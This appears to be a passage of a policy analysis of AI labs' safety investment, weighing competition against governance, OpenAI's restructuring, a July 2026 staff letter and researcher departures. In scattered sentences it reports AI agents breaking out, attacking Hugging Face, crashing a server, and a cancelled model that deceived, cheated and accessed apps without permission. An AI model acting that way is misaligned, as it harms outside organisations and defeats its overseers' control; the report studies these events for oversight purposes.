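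OpenAI's audited results for 2025 were leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports, lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The size of those payments does not indicate which teams used the compute.

Securities rules do not require companies to report safety spending separately. Investors mainly need to know what a company earns, owes and risks, and a lab can describe AI safety as a business risk without disclosing how much it spends to reduce that risk.

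### What counts as safety

ETO acknowledges that there is no accepted standard for what belongs in AI safety research, so it wrote its own very broad definition. Its count includes work on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and making models' decisions easier to explain. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers only technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". It leaves out policy, secure data centres and deliberate misuse, so a filter that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist would not count as safety work.

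Such choices can greatly change how companies rank. The ten companies that ETO credits with the most safety articles include IBM and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO credits Alibaba with 125 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, while the Future of Life Institute found 4 from 2023 to May 2026. The different periods can't explain much of that gap.

The definition of safety staff can also determine whether a lab's safety share is rising or falling. Suppose the lab that grew from 500 people to 5,000 also hired staff to moderate its products, protect its systems and monitor its AI agents. The numbers are invented, and each row includes everyone in the rows above it.

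| Staff counted as safety | Company of 500 | Company of 5,000 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and dangerous-capability testing | 50 (10%) | 150 (3%) | Down |
| Plus product safeguards and moderation | 60 (12%) | 500 (10%) | Down |
| Plus security | 75 (15%) | 900 (18%) | Up |
| Plus monitoring of AI agents | 75 (15%) | 950 (19%) | Up |

The safety share has fallen by more than two-thirds under the narrowest definition and risen by more than a quarter under the broadest.

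There are good arguments for the broader definitions. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so security is part of keeping it safe. The breakouts at OpenAI in 2026 were failures of security and monitoring, and better alignment research alone might not have prevented them in time. Product moderation protects people from harm that is already happening. But a lab would pay for much of this work even if it did not care about catastrophic risks, to protect its trade secrets and keep its customers. The top row is the most relevant for judging whether product pressure displaces research with no immediate commercial use, while all four rows matter for judging how well the public is protected.

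Compute figures have the same problem. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured by then, while its 20% monitoring overhead in 2026 is relative only to the inference being monitored. If a lab has 1,000 units of compute and its monitors cover 100 units of inference, the monitoring takes 20 units, or 2% of the total, and none of that goes to alignment research. If the same lab had only 50 units when it made a pledge like OpenAI's, it pledged 10 units, or 1% of what it has now. Neither 20% figure would mean that the lab uses a fifth of its compute for safety, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

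### Whether safety investment has fallen

No public data series shows a fall in safety investment across the industry. The numbers of safety researchers and safety papers have grown, and safety's share of AI research has held steady or risen. The index grades fell for half of the companies after the institute changed its indicators. Four leading labs weakened their promises to pause, but that does not show that they cut safety resources.

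This is less reassuring than it sounds, because product pressure would be most likely to appear in the missing data series. If every lab had halved the share of its compute that goes to safety research since 2023, these counts could still look much as they do now, because growth in the labs' total compute would have hidden the cut and academics would have kept publishing.

To settle the question, each lab would need to disclose a few figures for every year since 2022:

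- its total staff, and how many worked mainly on safety research, dangerous-capability testing, product safeguards, security and monitoring, with each person counted once;
- the percentage of its compute that went to each kind of safety work;
- how many of its safety teams' requests for compute it refused;
- for each major model, how many days testers had with a near-final version before release.

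Reporting safety work in separate categories would let readers apply their own definition of safety instead of the company's. Labs would also have to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever they reorganised, because otherwise moving 40 people between departments could look like a surge of hiring. An outside auditor could check the records. Labs might object that rivals would learn how much compute they have, but reporting safety's share as a percentage would not reveal the total.

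Headcounts would be the easiest measure of safety investment to start with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all returned the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. It asked about team size, and each company could have answered with a number.

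## Competition or company governance: testing the two explanations

Labs don't publish what share of their resources goes to safety each year, so nobody can test the competition and governance explanations directly. But the two lead to different expectations about which labs cut safety work, when, and where unhappy researchers went afterwards. The public record is detailed enough to check some of these expectations.

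### What each explanation predicts

If competition reduces safety investment, that investment should fall by similar amounts at every competing lab. Cuts should come around the time of rivals' releases, and insiders should name rivals when they explain what went wrong, even if they admire their own leaders.

If the cause is how particular people run particular companies, labs with the same rivals would likely treat their safety teams very differently. Cuts to those teams would likely follow internal power shifts, such as the failed attempt to remove Altman. Many researchers who leave would likely join another lab, because someone who blames OpenAI's leaders can do the same work under better ones. They would have little to gain by switching if they thought competition caused the same problems at every lab.

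The predictions about timing are the weakest, because labs now release models so often. As an illustration, take a lab with four rivals that each release five notable models a year at random times. The chance that at least one rival released a model in the two weeks before any given date is

1 − e^(−20 × 14/365) ≈ 0.54.

More than half of the lab's decisions would therefore seem to follow a rival's release, including some unrelated to competition. Major power struggles are rarer, so a cut to safety resources soon after one is less likely to be a coincidence.

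The other predictions have flaws too. Labs don't face identical pressure, since Google has large profits and xAI started years behind. An executive who wanted a smaller safety team anyway can blame a rival, and a researcher can join another lab for the money.

### Checking the cases

| Company | Change in safety work | Timing | Cause that insiders or managers named | Where safety leavers went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
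| OpenAI | Teams closed; 2023 compute pledge apparently unmet | Shortage reportedly worse after the board crisis; GPT-4o date allegedly set to beat Google | Mostly leaders and products in 2024; pace in 2026 | Anthropic, new AI companies, nonprofits |
| Anthropic | No known cut; promise to pause dropped | No known power shift | The race | Mostly out of the labs; one to OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Team grew until at least 2024; one late safety report | Late report during a rush to release | Few complaints; one resignation over a military contract | Too few to tell |
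| Meta | Product review shrank; work on catastrophic risk grew | After cost-cutting and a push into generative AI | Automation | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Team of about 30 cut to none | Began before ChatGPT | Demands from the top for speed | Unknown |
| xAI | Two or three people for most of 2025 | No earlier level to compare | Catching up with rivals; leaders' dislike of safety work | One to a nonprofit; others unknown |

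These records differ too much for competition alone to explain them. Four labs weakened their promises to pause, which is the closest thing to a common decline, though unpublished cuts could have been more similar across labs.

The best comparison of two labs under similar pressure comes from August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and models from both had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic, usually the more cautious company, said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, and a few days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This seems to support the governance explanation, but OpenAI also had the more serious incident to deal with. Anthropic paused some training that summer too, so the companies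 behaved more alike than their statements suggested.

Anthropic's critics mostly blame competition between AI companies. Joe Benton left the company's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that the problem is "not about one particular company". He said Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. In 2024, OpenAI's critics had mostly blamed its leaders. Competition may have intensified between 2024 and 2026, or Anthropic's staff may trust their leaders more than OpenAI's staff did and so look for the cause elsewhere.

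The leavers' next jobs seem to fit the same pattern. Of nine well-known people who left OpenAI in 2024, Leike, Schulman, Weng and Sutskever joined or founded other AI companies, and the other five went into research, policy or advocacy outside the labs. Sharma, Coxon and Benton did not join a rival when they left Anthropic. Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), and Benton was moving to METR, the outside evaluator. But people who consider Anthropic the most responsible lab have no better lab to go to, even if competition caused none of its faults, so their choices are weaker evidence for the competition explanation than they appear.

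Evidence is most limited for Meta, Microsoft and xAI, where few safety staff have said publicly why they left. Most insider testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the apparent difference between companies may be due to how freely their staff talk. Testing the predictions about timing would require dated launch plans and budgets. The closest public evidence is the recording of a Microsoft manager explaining why he was shrinking a team.

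### OpenAI's restructuring and the word "safely"

A company's stated purpose is a poor guide to how it will treat a safety team. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity. They differ much more in who can overrule their leaders. Google DeepMind answers to its parent company's management and, like Meta, Microsoft and xAI, has no separate trust or nonprofit above it. Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of the board. OpenAI has a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose role changed in 2025.

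The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim traces how investors helped bring about OpenAI's restructuring (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure in October 2025 after securing concessions. The foundation kept 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

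Ebrahim concludes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. That overstates the loss, because the foundation's power to choose directors does not depend on the size of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms:

- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
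- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second director also had to serve only on the foundation's board.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the one at Anthropic, where directors have to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. It is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early release for the revenue can argue that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner, and outsiders cannot know the director's real motive.

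The people applying the rule also have divided duties. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second foundation-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. Ten months later the group was more worried, and found no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee, made up of part-time board members, had any staff of its own (Not For Private Gain, 2026). If it has none, the foundation could act, because the California agreement requires OpenAI to supply the resources the foundation reasonably needs and lets the foundation's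 board make the final decision if they disagree.

Ebrahim also noticed that OpenAI had changed its mission statement. On its tax form for 2022, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, it dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim takes this as a sign that profit now matters more to OpenAI than the safety of its products.

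The change to OpenAI's mission statement is weak evidence about safety teams. The company's charter has used almost the same words as the new version since 2018, and the company filed the form in 2025, more than a year after it closed the Superalignment team. But the missing word now matters legally, because directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone. Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold them to account for safety when the mission does not mention it.

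### Whether any structure has stopped a cut or a launch

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a governance structure has slowed a launch at any of the six companies. In the quoted testimony, Kolter did not say which models he meant or how long they were delayed, and the company may have accepted the delays only because they mattered little to it.

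It is less clear whether the structure contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*, reported that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. If OpenAI's managers made the decision themselves, it shows that they were willing to lose sales for safety, but not that anyone could have forced them to cancel the model.

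On other occasions formal powers did not help much. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to fire Altman, but he was back within days. Anthropic's trust did not prevent the company from dropping its promise to pause. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, but that power is little use if the danger arises inside the company and the committee hears about it afterwards. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

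No board, trust or committee is publicly known to have stopped a lab from cutting a safety team. The California agreement gives OpenAI's committee authority over safety processes and releases, but sets no minimum for safety staff or compute. A director might have privately talked a chief executive out of a cut without outsiders hearing about it.

### Other possible causes

Ordinary reorganisation explains part of the record. OpenAI's commercial executives were leaving in the summer of 2026 along with its safety leaders, and Meta's job cuts that year affected the whole company. If reorganisation were the main cause, safety teams would close no more often than other teams of the same size and age, but nobody has published that comparison. Reorganisation can't explain why managers at OpenAI reportedly refused to give a team compute that the company had promised it.

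Personal conflict after the board crisis is quite a good explanation for the complaints at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, but it explains later ones less well. The dispute was still bitter enough to dominate the trial more than two years later. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that witnesses kept returning to the management styles and trustworthiness of Altman and Musk. Complaints caused by a feud should fade once the people involved have left. Sutskever, Leike, Murati and McGrew all left OpenAI in 2024, but Robinson was still complaining about hurried launches in October 2026.

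Some of the conflict was about which research to do. A company that stops believing in long-term theoretical work may close one safety team and hire for another, which looks like neglect to the people it has let down. OpenAI's shift in 2024 from safety work on future systems to work on current ones fits this account. Google DeepMind's safety team made a similar shift, but hardly anyone resigned in protest, perhaps because the researchers chose the new direction themselves.

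Better pay is a plausible reason for some departures. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a number of well-known researchers were leaving Google DeepMind, many for OpenAI and Anthropic and some, such as David Silver, for their own companies. Few of them had complained about safety. A safety researcher who moves between labs may therefore be responding to the same job market as other researchers, which weakens the governance explanation's prediction about leavers. Pay does not explain the departures of Kokotajlo or Coxon, who were both prepared to lose equity.

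Investor pressure before a stock listing, by contrast, came too late to explain most of the cases. Nolan reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering in June 2026, aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. By then Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had closed most of the teams in dispute. As their listings approached, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

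The effect may come after the stock market listings. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its power to appoint directors. Delaware's attorney general must also get advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These rules would make it hard to remove the safeguards secretly, but they would not stop directors from using them less.

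### The combined view and what would refute it

None of these causes covers all six companies, and neither does competition or governance alone. The combined view is that competition creates the pressure and governance determines how much of it reaches the safety team. In its simplest form,

*c* = *p* × *t*,

where *c* is the share of its safety work that a lab loses, *p* is the share it would lose if nobody resisted the pressure, and *t* is the fraction of the pressure that the lab's leaders and directors let through.

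This implies that the gap between labs should widen as competition intensifies, which neither explanation predicts by itself. If *p* is 10%, a lab that lets through a fifth of the pressure loses 2% of its safety work, and one that lets through four-fifths loses 8%. If the race becomes twice as intense, they lose 4% and 16%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 12. If competition were the only cause, there should be hardly any gap, and if governance were the only cause, the gap should not depend on what rivals do.

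Three findings would count heavily against the combined view:

- Labs with very different governance lost about the same share of their safety work when the race intensified.
- Labs cut safety work just as much in quiet periods as in intense ones.
- Several labs changed their governance, and their response to rivals stayed the same.

Some tests of this kind are already under way. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, day-to-day control of DeepMind changed hands in August 2026, and Anthropic has been selling shares to the public. Anyone with yearly safety figures could compare each company before and after its change. Without them, the combined view is too easy to defend, because a supporter can attribute any cut to a high *p* or a high *t*.

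Some cases limit how much competition can explain. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team before the race over chatbots had begun, so labs can cut safety work for largely unrelated reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a more basic objection in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He thinks putting more resources into alignment would serve every lab's own interests, partly because customers would buy more from a lab they trusted. If he is right, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that labs would make even without rivals.

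Competition and governance also affect each other. The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI helped to change its governance, and a race that requires that much money can weaken the structures meant to resist it. That outcome is not inevitable, since Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion and still has its trust. People inside a lab can also add to the competitive pressure if they exaggerate the threat from rivals, as Coxon suggested.

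A lab can sometimes resist competitive pressure on its own. The research organisation RAND modelled competition over AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) summarises the finding that the incentives to speed up persist until the competitors have some way to coordinate. But OpenAI slowed Astra by itself in August 2026, which it would not have done in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a lab slowing a model over cyber risks. The restraint was brief, as OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back on 28 August and announced Astra's release six days later in its *Safety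 overview* (2026).

### The July 2026 staff letter

Many people inside the labs say that competition is the shared cause. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration they expect once AI systems do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

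A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By 4 August there were more than 1,300 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). They included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did Mark Chen, who reorganised OpenAI's safety teams that month, and Anca Dragan, who oversees safety at Google DeepMind.

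Andrew Trask compared the first day's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the count, noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. People sign more readily when their chief executive has signed, so the differences between labs don't measure how worried the staff are.

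The letter is good evidence that the belief in a trap is common at rival companies, including among decision-makers. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. But the signatories did not claim that any safety team had lost staff or compute because of the race. The explanation also suits their employers, because executives who blame the race don't have to defend their own budgets. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Benton's statement is more persuasive on this point, because he had already left and had no budget to defend.

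Signatories and critics both raised concerns. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Benton both said that antitrust law could punish competitors for agreeing to hold back. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories had played down the danger by writing that a good future was "not guaranteed".

### Leaving or staying

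By September 2026, some lab leaders were asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint they felt unable to impose alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio thought safety-minded employees should not wait for governments or rivals to act. On 8 October, he addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026).

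Bengio accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit and a race they believe they are in. He rejects their conclusion that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted. In his view the companies have given safety research a lower priority, and the research that remains is not slowing the race enough, partly because safety work can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He gave no staffing or compute figures. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he was inviting readers to join organisations like his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

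People who stay reply that leaving removes an internal check on the company. Benton says many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders can also object while a model is still in training. Outside evaluators rely on them too. If Benton's old colleagues all followed him to METR, it would have more staff but fewer contacts at the company they left.

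The reply assumes that objections from inside change decisions. Jain's team tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI cancelled it, which supports the people who stay. Robinson's decision to resign over the pace of launches supports Bengio. Staying may also become a habit. Bengio quotes Coxon describing colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even though they thought it might spiral out of control.

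The effect of a resignation depends on which explanation is right. If one company's governance is at fault, a researcher can move to a rival that treats safety work well, and the badly run lab loses talent. But if competition between labs is the cause, a single resignation weakens safety at one lab without slowing any of them. Bengio's proposal would work better if many people left several labs at once, because no company would then gain much on the others.

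A credible threat to leave may achieve more than leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how strong such a threat can be, though they used it to bring Altman back. Safety researchers are a small minority of the staff at every lab, so they could put the same pressure on a chief executive only if many colleagues from other teams joined them.
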